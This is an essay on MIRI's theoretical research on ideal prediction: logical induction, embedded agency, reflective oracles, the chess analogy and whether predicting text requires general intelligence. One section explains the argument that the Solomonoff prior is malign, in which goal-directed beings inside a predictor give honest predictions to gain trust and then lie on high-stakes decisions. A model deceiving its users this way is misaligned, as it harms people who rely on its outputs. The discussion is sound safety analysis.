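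Logical uncertainty is closely connected to the problem of a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. A mind smaller than its world can't fully simulate it, even if it knows all the laws of physics, so it has to guess at their consequences. MIRI suggested that the largest obstacle to formally understanding reliable general-purpose agents might be not knowing how agents behave without logical omniscience. This emphasis on logic was not a prediction about how engineers would build AI. MIRI explained in a written exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-proving programs any more than people do.

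### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result on this problem came out in September 2016, shortly after its second agenda. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A slow proof-finding program adds new theorems to a list every day. The reasoner should come to give high probabilities to true sentences long before the program proves them.

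"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Each day, traders look at the prices and place orders. At most one of the sentences "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" can be true. If shares in both cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for \$1.20 and will never have to pay out more than \$1. A trader who does this every day is guaranteed at least 20 cents a day without knowing what the program outputs.

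A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, states the main theorem that, for any proof-finding process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion.

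The algorithm that proves the theorem works roughly as follows.

1. List all the efficient traders in some order, and on day n consider the first n of them.
2. Give the traders fixed budgets, and scale down any order that could lose more than a trader has left.
3. Combine their orders into one large fund, with smaller shares for traders further down the list.
4. Find prices at which the fund's orders could gain almost nothing that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.
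5. Use these prices as the day's probabilities, update the list of theorems and repeat.

The algorithm can raise a share's price if the fund would buy it and lower the price if the fund would sell it. Because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no further adjustment. The gain allowed in the fourth step shrinks quickly enough that the fund's total gain never exceeds a fixed limit. If a trader could exploit the market, the fund would profit without limit from its share in that trader, so no trader can.

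The reasoner then has many of the properties one would want. Its probabilities for "the nth digit of π is a 7" approach 10% for large n, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits better. It also learns which probabilities it currently assigns, and avoids the paradoxes that often arise when a system reasons about itself.

The fund resembles Solomonoff's mixture, with traders in place of programs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor does at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, in the sense of dominance. This does not contradict Putnam's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, because the result concerns the beliefs the inductor would approach after unlimited computation, not the ones it has when the next bit arrives.

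By late 2016, MIRI's researchers had a predictor that a computer could run in principle. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The list of traders is in an arbitrary order, so a useful trader may come after an astronomical number of useless ones. Finding the prices is just as hard. With only fifty sentences and prices in whole cents, a brute-force search would face about 10^100 combinations. The guarantees hold only in the limit or after a very long time, and the algorithm does not choose which questions to work on.

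A network faces a small version of the same problem in pretraining. It does a fixed amount of calculation before each token, so it often can't work out the answer to a sum that appears in the text. Log-loss still rewards it for giving sensible probabilities to the possible answers. Developers did not need a theory of logical uncertainty to train networks this way, although such a theory might help show when to trust the guesses.

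### Later repairs

MIRI kept working on these faults. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles facing an agent that must fit its model of the world inside that world and reason about itself as another physical object. A companion text, MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, allows for solutions that cannot run on a computer, so its objection to AIXI is not that AIXI cannot be run.

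Researchers have made the most progress on worlds that contain a second agent as powerful as the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a computer could approximate from below, and that AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. So if two AIXI agents meet, neither one's hypotheses include the other.

MIRI's researchers found a way around this in 2015, partly with Christiano. They imagined a device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 50%?", even when the program itself uses the oracle. A program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle said, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random when the true probability is exactly 50%. The program then outputs 1 half of the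 time, which is consistent with either answer. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. Computers can approximate a suitable reflective oracle better and better over time, so the approach also suggests a way to approximate AIXI. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It is unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself, since it has nothing to gain from faster hardware.

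They also examine the most obvious repair, which is to have Solomonoff's mixture predict the agent's actions along with its observations, so that the same laws can explain both. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but in a post introducing the paper, Wyeth (2025) reports having looked for a solid proof and found none. In one very simple world, each observation repeats the agent's last action, and for some sequences of actions the mixture never learns this reliably. But the proof uses actions picked to confuse the mixture, and an agent might never choose such actions itself. Rescaling the mixture's predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to worlds that involve chance.

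*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers a version of that question for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Kusum proves that when every second bit of a sequence follows a rule, possibly one involving chance, the predictor learns the rule without having to model the other bits, which can be arbitrary. The bound on its total squared error has the same form as Solomonoff's 1978 bound, except that K measures only the length of the rule. The result is relevant to embedded agents because a mind smaller than its world can at best learn rules for parts of it. The question remains open for Solomonoff's original mixture.

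If computing power is unlimited, these results largely solve the problem of how an agent can include agents as powerful as itself among its hypotheses. They do not solve the diamond problem or explain how a machine with limited computing power should reason about the hardware it runs on. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation founded on the idea that powerful agents will come to resemble AIXI, launched in July 2026. *Announcing AIXI Labs* lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

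### Reasoners inside the mixture

Christiano's 2016 argument is different because it concerns a predictor that has no goals and takes no actions. It starts from the universal prior, the weights that Solomonoff gave to programs. A later essay, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. The argument can be broken into seven steps.

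1. People use the mixture to make an important decision.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, since Solomonoff's rule has no penalty for long running times.
3. Intelligent beings with goals of their own evolve in some of these universes.
4. Some of them discover that their universe has simple laws, and realise that a program simulating it would have noticeable weight in mixtures like this one.
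5. They see a chance to influence other universes, because people there act on the mixture's predictions.
6. They guess which parts of their universe such a program would read its output from, and arrange for accurate predictions to appear there. The program gains weight as its predictions come true.
7. When a decision matters enough to them, they put a false prediction there instead.

Dominance does not protect against this failure. Suppose the beings' program has 99% of the weight and assigns probability 1 to the wrong bit, while every other program assigns probability 1 to the true bit. The mixture then gives the true bit a probability of 1% and loses about 6.6 bits. This small loss is well within the guarantee, but the people who relied on the prediction may have made a disastrous choice.

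The argument depends on whether this roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. A direct program might simulate our universe and then pick out one person at one keyboard, which could take many bits. The essay estimates that a universe with intelligent life might need only about 16 bytes, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The beings in that universe could work out the rest. They would consider only people who use a mixture that favours their universe, which the essay guesses leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They would also ignore unimportant decisions, leaving perhaps one in a thousand. Each halving of the possibilities saves one bit, so concentrating on these cases saves them about 30 to 40 bits.

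A program whose predictions are honest at first and false later need not be longer than one whose predictions stay honest, because the simulated beings choose to lie and nobody has to write the lie into the program. According to the essay, weight falls so quickly with length that a single universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. If so, civilisations that push predictions in opposite directions would not fully cancel out, although some people expect them to. However, simulating other universes might take more resources than the influence is worth.

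The best objection is that the beings inside a simulated universe can't tell which part of it the program reads, or how the program turns what it reads into zeros and ones. If they guess wrong, their efforts achieve nothing, and interfering could ruin the match if their universe already happens to fit the data. Christiano replies that programs without such interference have a similar difficulty. The bits from one particular camera are also a strange thing to read out of a universe, so the beings only have to control a larger share of the simple ways of reading one than that camera accounts for. It is very hard to judge whether they could, and the essay's numbers are guesses, so the argument establishes little more than a possibility.

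The literal argument also does not apply to language models, because a network that performs a fixed amount of calculation per token can't simulate a universe until civilisations appear in it. But a search for good predictors may still find one that contains something with goals of its own, which is a weaker version of the argument. Yudkowsky's characters had already agreed that the mixture would find programs that reason well, and Christiano was concerned about what goals those programs might have.

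This debate is partial evidence against the charge that MIRI neglected pure predictors. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people using an inductor to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. It credits conversations with "Scott, Critch, and Paul", presumably Garrabrant, Critch and Christiano. People at MIRI and close to it were therefore thinking about a powerful predictor of human writing that was not part of an agent. But they discussed it as an ideal that might be dangerous to use, not as something a company might soon build. The argument also gave them a reason to think that agents would reappear inside any sufficiently good predictor. Anyone who believed that had less reason to care whether developers started with a predictor or an agent.

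### What the choice of problems left out

Soares and Fallenstein say they chose problems for the 2014 agenda that people could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, and that would be unsafe to leave to future machines. They also wanted tools specifically for aligning AI systems, rather than for making them intelligent. Solomonoff's guarantee of good prediction is mostly about making systems intelligent, so it was a poor topic by their criteria.

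MIRI's researchers thought it might be possible to design generally intelligent systems before understanding reliable reasoning well enough to align them, and they did not claim that the faults they studied would prevent anyone from building powerful AI. They also wrote that an agent which optimises its own observations, as AIXI does, may well be capable of reaching superintelligence. Their list of faults was therefore not evidence that large predictors would fail.

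Soares wrote that if Hutter's framework described the problem intelligent agents face, general intelligence would be reduced to approximating AIXI. He rejected that condition, for good reasons, and turned to the problems the framework leaves out. The same reasoning about prediction alone would have suggested that predicting text well is a matter of approximating Solomonoff induction, because pretraining fits Solomonoff's framework quite well. The network's predictions can't change the text, nothing in the text can damage the computer, and the score depends only on the next token. Soares considered these assumptions unrealistic for an agent in the world, but they are nearly true of a network in pretraining. They stop being true when developers connect the network to other software and give it tasks, and the problems of embedded agents then become practical ones.

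MIRI's choice took up researchers' time. *Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages, and two of its five authors, Critch and Taylor, also helped write the 2016 agenda on machine learning. They and their colleagues spent much of that period looking for a predictor without the ideal's faults. Neither agenda includes the question of how capable a predictor could become with those faults.

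## What an idealized theory can say about how AI will be built

MIRI's researchers studied ideal reasoners to understand problems, not to forecast anything. They thought that people who could not say how to solve a problem given unlimited computing power did not yet understand it. Looking for such solutions, however impractical, is called unbounded analysis, and MIRI's standard example of its value was the history of computer chess.

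### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s, Americans could pay to see the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent is free to choose too.

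Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that would play perfectly.

1. List every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. The rules guarantee an end, because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.
2. Mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. Work backwards, assuming that both players always choose the move that is best for them.
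4. Play the move that leads to the best result.

Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about 1,000. A game of 40 moves then has about 10^120 variations. At a million variations a second, he wrote, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years. (By his own figures it would be nearer 10^106.)

He devoted most of the paper to a version that a real computer could run. It looks a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. In his example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. By then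 programmers had found important shortcuts, such as ways to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move, and computers had become much faster.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that Poe could not have begun to write a chess program because he did not know what the work consisted of. Shannon supplied the missing concepts by describing a tree of possible moves and a way of working back through it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to supply the missing concepts for general intelligence.

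Shannon criticised Poe for a different mistake, that of assuming a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally. He also mentions a device built in 1914 by the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. A fixed set of rules is enough for that ending, so Torres y Quevedo did not need a theory of perfect play. With it, he had already shown that gears and switches could respond to an opponent who chose their own moves.

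### What the method claims

Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, applies the same test to AI. He argues that someone who can't say how to write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter is probably not ready to write a practical version. Describing the ideal program is meant to reveal the concepts a practical design will need and any gaps in one's reasoning. Soares does not expect anyone to run it. Deep Blue never searched the full tree of moves, and DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. He allows that engineers can get far without this kind of theory. He thinks researchers could have made good progress on neural networks without formal probability theory, but would have lacked the tools to work out, for example, which facts a system can't learn because of its starting assumptions.

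He then divides the open problems in AI into those that people know how to solve by brute force and those that they do not, and says that MIRI works only on the second kind. Making diamond is a problem of the second kind, because nobody could write the program even for the Jupiter-sized computer. Answering questions in ordinary language belongs to the first kind. Soares imagines an indestructible box that shows a conversation, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a limited version of AIXI would become very good at answering. He adds that language processing was nowhere near solved in practice. In a footnote, he describes deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that people could solve in principle but that had until recently been wildly intractable.

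This division probably explains more about the missing forecast than any doubt about the power of prediction. Under Soares's classification, building a machine that converses was already a solved problem in principle. He left the work of making it practical to the rest of the field because he thought that work mattered more for making AI capable than for making it safe. But the order in which capable systems arrive depends largely on which problems with a known brute-force solution become practical to solve first, and a research group that sets all of those problems aside has little reason to think about that order.

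Shannon described ideal chess play in a paragraph, worked out how much computation it would take, and went on to what a computer of his day could do. Because his paper covered both the ideal and the practical limits, it was a fair guide to how people would build chess programs for decades. MIRI's method deliberately leaves out how much computation the ideal would take.

### Problems for any advanced system

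The last column of this table applies the 2014 agenda's four criteria for choosing problems to the question of how capable a machine could become by learning to predict text. MIRI did not take up that question.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does the question about text meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tractable | Researchers can make progress now | Partly, for those with enough computing power |
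| Uncrowded | Few people work on it, and ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve it | No |
| Focused | It helps people align systems in particular, as opposed to making them intelligent | No |
| Not delegable | People can't safely leave it to future machines | No |

The question fails three of the four tests, whatever MIRI's researchers believed about the answer. Even a vital topic could fail. Soares and Fallenstein describe program verification, the use of mathematics to check that software does what it should, as absolutely crucial for reliable programs, but they leave it out because many others were already studying it.

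They also wanted problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, so the work would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. On the agenda's web page, they explained that they concentrated on formal foundations because little was known about how these systems would be designed. Soares went further and argued that the results would help with such systems "regardless of their architecture". He thought that people are bad at predicting technology over long periods but fairly good at laying theoretical foundations decades early, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church did for computing and Andrey Kolmogorov did for probability. So MIRI chose researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, not for skill at forecasting.

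A result that holds for every possible design doesn't depend on which design comes first, so forecasting the architecture seemed unnecessary as well as difficult. The weakness in this reasoning is that problems every advanced system will eventually face need not be equally urgent. MIRI had only three researchers when Soares wrote his essay, so it had good reason to ask which problems would come up first. The answer would have been different for a system with a written-out decision procedure than for a trained network that nobody could read.

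MIRI soon stopped relying on this policy alone. According to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute retitled the older agenda to distinguish it from the one on machine learning, which its researchers would pursue in parallel.

### Two assumptions about design

MIRI was less neutral about design than Soares suggested. It preferred transparent approaches, and gave as an example "precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms". A genetic algorithm makes random changes to many candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best, so it can find a design that works without anyone knowing why.

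The 2014 agenda and Soares's essay use the same experiment to show the danger. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors that a human designer would have relied on. Testers would never have seen this in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. The circuit would also have failed in a room with no computers.

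The experiment is a good argument for understanding a system before trusting it, but it is not evidence that the first powerful systems would be understandable. Soares and Fallenstein did not claim that they would be. They wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence, though probably not in a form anyone could align. Deep networks were the obvious candidate even then, and Soares complained that researchers were advancing their capabilities without a theory of why they worked. MIRI's researchers had therefore described, in general terms, the kind of system that arrived first, but they treated it as the outcome to avoid and studied the kind of design a careful developer would prefer.

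Soares and Fallenstein also assumed self-improvement. They thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that would then create a superintelligence or become one, rather than specify a superintelligence directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the initial system reasoned about its successors. It could not work out what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. They compare this problem to verifying an artificial general that must run a whole war, which is harder than verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement.

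Soares and Fallenstein therefore studied systems that use formal proof to approve their successors. They reasoned that engineers use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilots. But Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency. A system that can't prove its own reasoning is sound can't certify a successor that reasons in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that real systems would rely entirely on logic, but considered it a good place to start.

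The agenda was right that AI systems would help develop later ones. They now do, and Kaplan's reply to OpenAI proposes that companies track how much AI speeds up research. But developers create each new model by training a network and then testing it, without needing an earlier model to prove anything about the result. Someone who pictures an initial system reasoning carefully about its own redesign will probably picture a program with a clear structure for it to reason about, which the numbers inside a trained network don't have.

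### What the critics said in 2015

Some readers doubted from the start that theory could come first. One commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* that safety and capability must develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

Jacob Cannell, who had written an essay on the brain as a general learning machine, made a more detailed case in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse formally. He thought that starting from the assumption of unlimited computing power could make a problem harder to think about. Soares answered that a program can always leave spare computing power unused. Another commenter replied that the assumption could still lead people to focus on the wrong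 questions. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single, maximally detailed model of the world, so its designers worry about where the carbon atoms are in that model. A machine with limited resources would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, and AI developers would have to make that switching work to get a capable machine.

Soares's best reply was that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s, whose programs applied large collections of handwritten rules, could also have said that the world was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods with a principled one. Soares expected more steps like that. Cannell countered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were by then displacing them almost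 everywhere. He added that a network's complexity is generated automatically, so people can write simpler code. Cannell was right on this point, and later developments have strengthened his case.

To explain what he thought was missing, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to describe a system that takes in lots of data and gradually forms descriptions at many levels, and then to walk him through its discovery of general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected to hear "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time", which is what a programmer would say today. Cannell didn't expect that answer either. He did expect neural networks, but he thought the programmer would know in fair detail what their circuits were doing.

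Cannell got closer because he asked how much computation intelligence requires, a question that unbounded analysis excludes. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second, far fewer than the 10^18 or more basic switching operations in a graphics processor. If the brain is that efficient, he argued, successful general AI will probably have a similar architecture. He also suggested that networks might come to resemble particular people by imitating them. But he mostly pictured populations of agents growing up in simulated worlds, so he did not forecast a large predictor of text either.

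A harsher critic, writing in a discussion of MIRI's new research forum, thought that work on unbounded versions of AIXI was probably wasted because, in the critic's view, AIXI had already shown that the pure theory of intelligence is very simple, so all the difficulty was practical. A researcher working for MIRI replied that a very simple theory of *safe* AI would be a great achievement, and that one could first design a safe system around Solomonoff induction and later ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. That order of work is sensible if there is plenty of time, but the critic expected general AI in 10 to 15 years, which the researcher considered fairly unlikely. The critic's timing looks better now, though the critic also expected a hodgepodge of special-purpose techniques, and one general training method has accounted for much more of the progress than that suggests.

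### Where the chess analogy breaks down

A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction later pointed out that Shannon's ideal requires a finite amount of computing, which a programmer can cut down gradually, while Solomonoff's requires an infinite amount. A chess program that looks one move ahead for each side examines about 1,000 positions and plays badly, but it would have been enough to answer Poe. Someone who doubts that a machine can reason about evidence could reply that no possible machine can carry out Solomonoff's ideal.

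Limiting program length and running time makes Solomonoff induction finite, but it helps less than stopping a search early does in chess. A limit of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, still leaves up to about 10^301 programs to run. A limit of 20 bits makes the calculation easy but excludes nearly every useful program. Stopping early works in chess because counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, whereas Solomonoff's rule gives no quick way to tell which untried programs are promising.

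Defenders of the theory can point to versions that a computer could run in principle. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) uses the speed prior, which penalizes long running times, to scale the universal approach down to a computable form. But a computable method can still need far more computation than is practical. Soares himself suspected that an ideal method for building models at several levels would be much easier to scale down than Solomonoff induction.

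So the chess analogy fails for forecasting how AI will be built. A programmer in 1950 could infer from Shannon's ideal, a tree of moves, that practical chess programs would search part of that tree, as Deep Blue did. But nothing about Solomonoff's ideal, a weighted list of all programs, suggests a neural network.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

A result within the theory also pointed towards experiment. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asks whether a predictor that computers can run could be almost as simple and general as Solomonoff's. He allows unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor guesses each bit of a sequence in turn, and it "learns" the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong.

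His main theorem is that a predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits. The proof starts from Putnam's construction, which produces, for any computable predictor, a sequence that it never learns and that is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n bits.

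Solomonoff's own rule can be both short and universal only because no computer can run it.

Predictors this powerful do exist. Legg describes one that runs every program of up to n bits and makes the same prediction as a program that has matched the data so far. It must start with the number of these programs that keep producing output forever, so that it can determine when to stop waiting for the others. That number takes about n bits to write down, and no general procedure can calculate it.

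A further theorem shows that mathematicians can't identify such predictors once n is large enough. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in some consistent formal system until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits, and then prints that predictor. If the search program is 900 bits long, plus at most 18 bits to specify the number 1,000, anything it prints has a complexity of at most 918 bits. But by the first theorem, the predictor must have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The search can therefore never succeed, so no such proof exists, even though many predictors do learn all these sequences. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and machine, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, about as much information as a line or two of plain text.

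Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extends this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

Taken literally, the theorems imply little about human text. Legg also proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10^30 steps. Only sequences that nobody could compute in practice therefore demand a complex predictor, and there is no reason to think that human writing is among them. The short predictor is too slow to use, since it might need about 6 × 10^60 steps to predict the 101st bit, and knowing that it exists does not help anyone find a fast one.

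The theorems thus hint at a method but don't prove that people had to discover language models by experiment. Still, the hint came from someone who knew the theory as well as anyone. The 2014 agenda cites Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence but not this paper. Soares does mention that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Legg's doctoral thesis among four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. He takes this as support for developing the theory first. It also suggests that the founders by then considered the theory of prediction and reward complete enough to move on from, and that their next step was to build learning machines and see what they could do.

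## Whether predicting human text demands general ability

If progress had to come from experiments with learning machines, researchers had to choose what data to train them on. Solomonoff's theory applies to every kind of sequence and doesn't specify which to use. Developers of language models chose human writing. The third step towards the forecast is the claim that human writing is sufficient training data, because a machine can't predict it well without acquiring general ability. MIRI's writers usually imagined an ideal predictor being given some other kind of data.

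### A lifetime of sensory input

In Arbital's dialogue, Ashley asks what probability Solomonoff induction assigns to a Canadian invasion of the United States. She suggests giving it a sequence of years, each marked by whether Canada invaded. Blaine says that a good prediction needs far more data than that. He would give the predictor everything Ashley has sensed since before birth. This includes all the text she has read, but as impulses from her retinas to her brain rather than as characters. The question then becomes how probable it is that the images reaching her eyes in the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years) will include a news headline announcing the invasion.

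To estimate how much data this is, Ashley supposes that her eyes work like a webcam with 1920 × 1080 pixels, 32 bits per pixel and 60 frames a second. That comes to about 4 gigabits a second. In under three hours, the webcam would record as much data as the roughly 5 TB of text that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

Ashley wants raw input because she suspects cheating. She thinks a programmer who first sorts the world into tidy symbols, such as a 1 for every day the sun rose, has already done the hard part. Her demand is fair as a test of a theory of reasoning. But human writing is data that people have already sorted in this way. Someone who writes "the sun rose at six" has picked out the sun from millions of coloured dots and left out everything irrelevant. An engineer who wants a capable machine, and isn't testing a theory of reasoning, should welcome data that people have already sorted.

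Another exchange in the dialogue supports learning from text, although neither character applies it to text. Ashley worries that a predictor that can't choose where to look will learn slowly. Blaine replies that her own brain chose where to point her eyes, so the record already contains the results of intelligent choices. Writers make such choices too, reporting experiments that someone thought worth doing and events that someone thought worth recording.

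### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much an intelligent observer could learn from a few pictures. It is set on an Earth where people as able as Einstein are common. Stars across the galaxy begin to flare up or dim, one second at a time, and astronomers record the pattern as bits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have 4,194,304 bits. Analysts notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other and that the pattern nearly repeats after 16,384 bits. They conclude that the bits form a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high, and one school of thought holds that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements in that space and looks nothing like what the main rival theory predicted. They learn from a third grid how the objects accelerate.

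The scientists have worked out much of another universe's physics from three frames of video. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, calls this passage wrong, or at least misleading. A rough calculation partly supports this. At 60 frames a second, an apple that has just left the branch falls about 5 millimetres by the third frame. Over that distance, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by far less than the width of an atom, so no camera could show which is right. Ashley guesses that the laws of physics would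 fit in a few kilobytes, and a single frame contains over 8 million bytes, but hardly any of them relate to gravity. An ideal reasoner would consider general relativity only because it considers every theory that is simple to state. Yudkowsky's claim is defensible in that sense, but it describes a mind with unlimited time to list theories, which no trainable machine has.

Writing plays only a small part in the story, near the end. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to give access to their internet, and read a few of their physics papers, learning more from the papers than the aliens had. The papers help minds that are already brilliant learn faster, whereas language models are trained on other people's papers from the start.

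### What human writing already contains

Soares and Fallenstein also started from sensory data in MIRI's 2014 agenda. They wanted machines to learn human goals, which involve notions such as money or flourishing people. A machine that learns from a camera has to discover these notions before anyone can use them to specify a goal. The agenda therefore lists the construction of "multi-level world-models" from sense data as an open problem, meaning models that describe the world at several levels of detail. In a large body of text, the word "money" already appears in millions of sentences about wages, debts and thefts. A predictor still has to learn how these things are connected, but people have already distinguished and named them.

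Text also has the advantage that word choice and meaning make up much more of the log-loss than they do in raw video, though this matters only to a limited learner. Suppose the last bit of each pixel in the webcam's video is random noise. Every frame then adds about two million bits of loss that no predictor can avoid. If the camera is pointed at a page, knowing the next word might reduce the loss by ten bits. Solomonoff's mixture would still achieve that reduction. A network of limited size, however, uses its capacity for whatever reduces the loss most, which in raw video is likely to be mostly predicting light, texture and motion.

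Text also leaves out much of what everyone can see, such as how a cup moves when nudged. Someone in 2014 could reasonably have feared that a machine that only read would learn to talk about the world without understanding it. Dismissing that fear required either an experiment or an argument that prediction forces understanding. Hutter had relied on such an argument since founding his compression prize in 2006, and Yudkowsky published a version of it in 2023.

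### Why the task has no human ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take much more intelligence than writing it. He is answering people who often argue that a machine trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it.

His first example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person writing the page chooses 17 and 19, multiplies them and writes "323, 17, 19". The predictor reads from left to right, so it sees 323 first and has to find the factors. A computer can easily multiply large primes, but recovering them from their product is so hard that common encryption methods rely on the difficulty. A predictor that can't factor might treat every prime of the right length as equally probable.

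| Length of each prime | Number of such primes | Loss on the first prime without factoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 digits | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| 10 digits | about 404 million | 28.6 bits |
| 300 digits | about 10^297 | about 987 bits |

A predictor that could factor the product would lose at most one bit, because it wouldn't know which prime the author had put first. Once the first prime is given, even a predictor that can't factor can find the second by division. If the author had put the primes before the product, the predictor would only have had to multiply. So the difficulty comes from the order of the text, and the author need not be intelligent at all.

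Although Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, he uses the example to show that a model can keep lowering its log-loss by improving beyond the abilities of whoever wrote the text. He makes the same point with a list of hashes (scrambled codes that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse), each followed by the message it came from.

Such lists are rare, so they would hardly affect training. If one pair of 300-digit primes appeared in every trillion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about a billionth of a bit per token. Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples matter more. The results section of a scientific paper contains numbers that the author read off an instrument, and a predictor has to anticipate them from the description of the experiment. News reports describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People make mistakes without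 trying, but a predictor has to know people well enough to guess which mistake they will make next. An author may spend an hour on a rap battle, but the network has to predict each word in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the general principle that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

He also contrasts this task with that of a generative adversarial network, which MIRI's 2016 agenda suggested for imitating people. The generator in such a network only has to fool a second network, so it could choose two primes, multiply them and print a convincing line without factoring anything. By Yudkowsky's later reasoning, then, the agenda suggested a method that demands less ability than plain prediction.

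Yudkowsky could in principle have published this argument fifteen years earlier, because it depends on nothing discovered after 2008. It requires only log-loss and some thought about who writes what, and he already knew that an ideal predictor would match any intelligent reasoner on any data. But the argument concerns what would reduce the loss, and a reader in 2008 would have had no reason to think that any network could get far in reducing it.

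### Replies to the argument

Many readers accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but objected to his argument for it. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that the title is a claim about what the models are, while the examples only support a claim about the task developers train them on. The first claim can be false even if the second is true, just as a student who learns history to pass an exam need not become a machine for passing exams.

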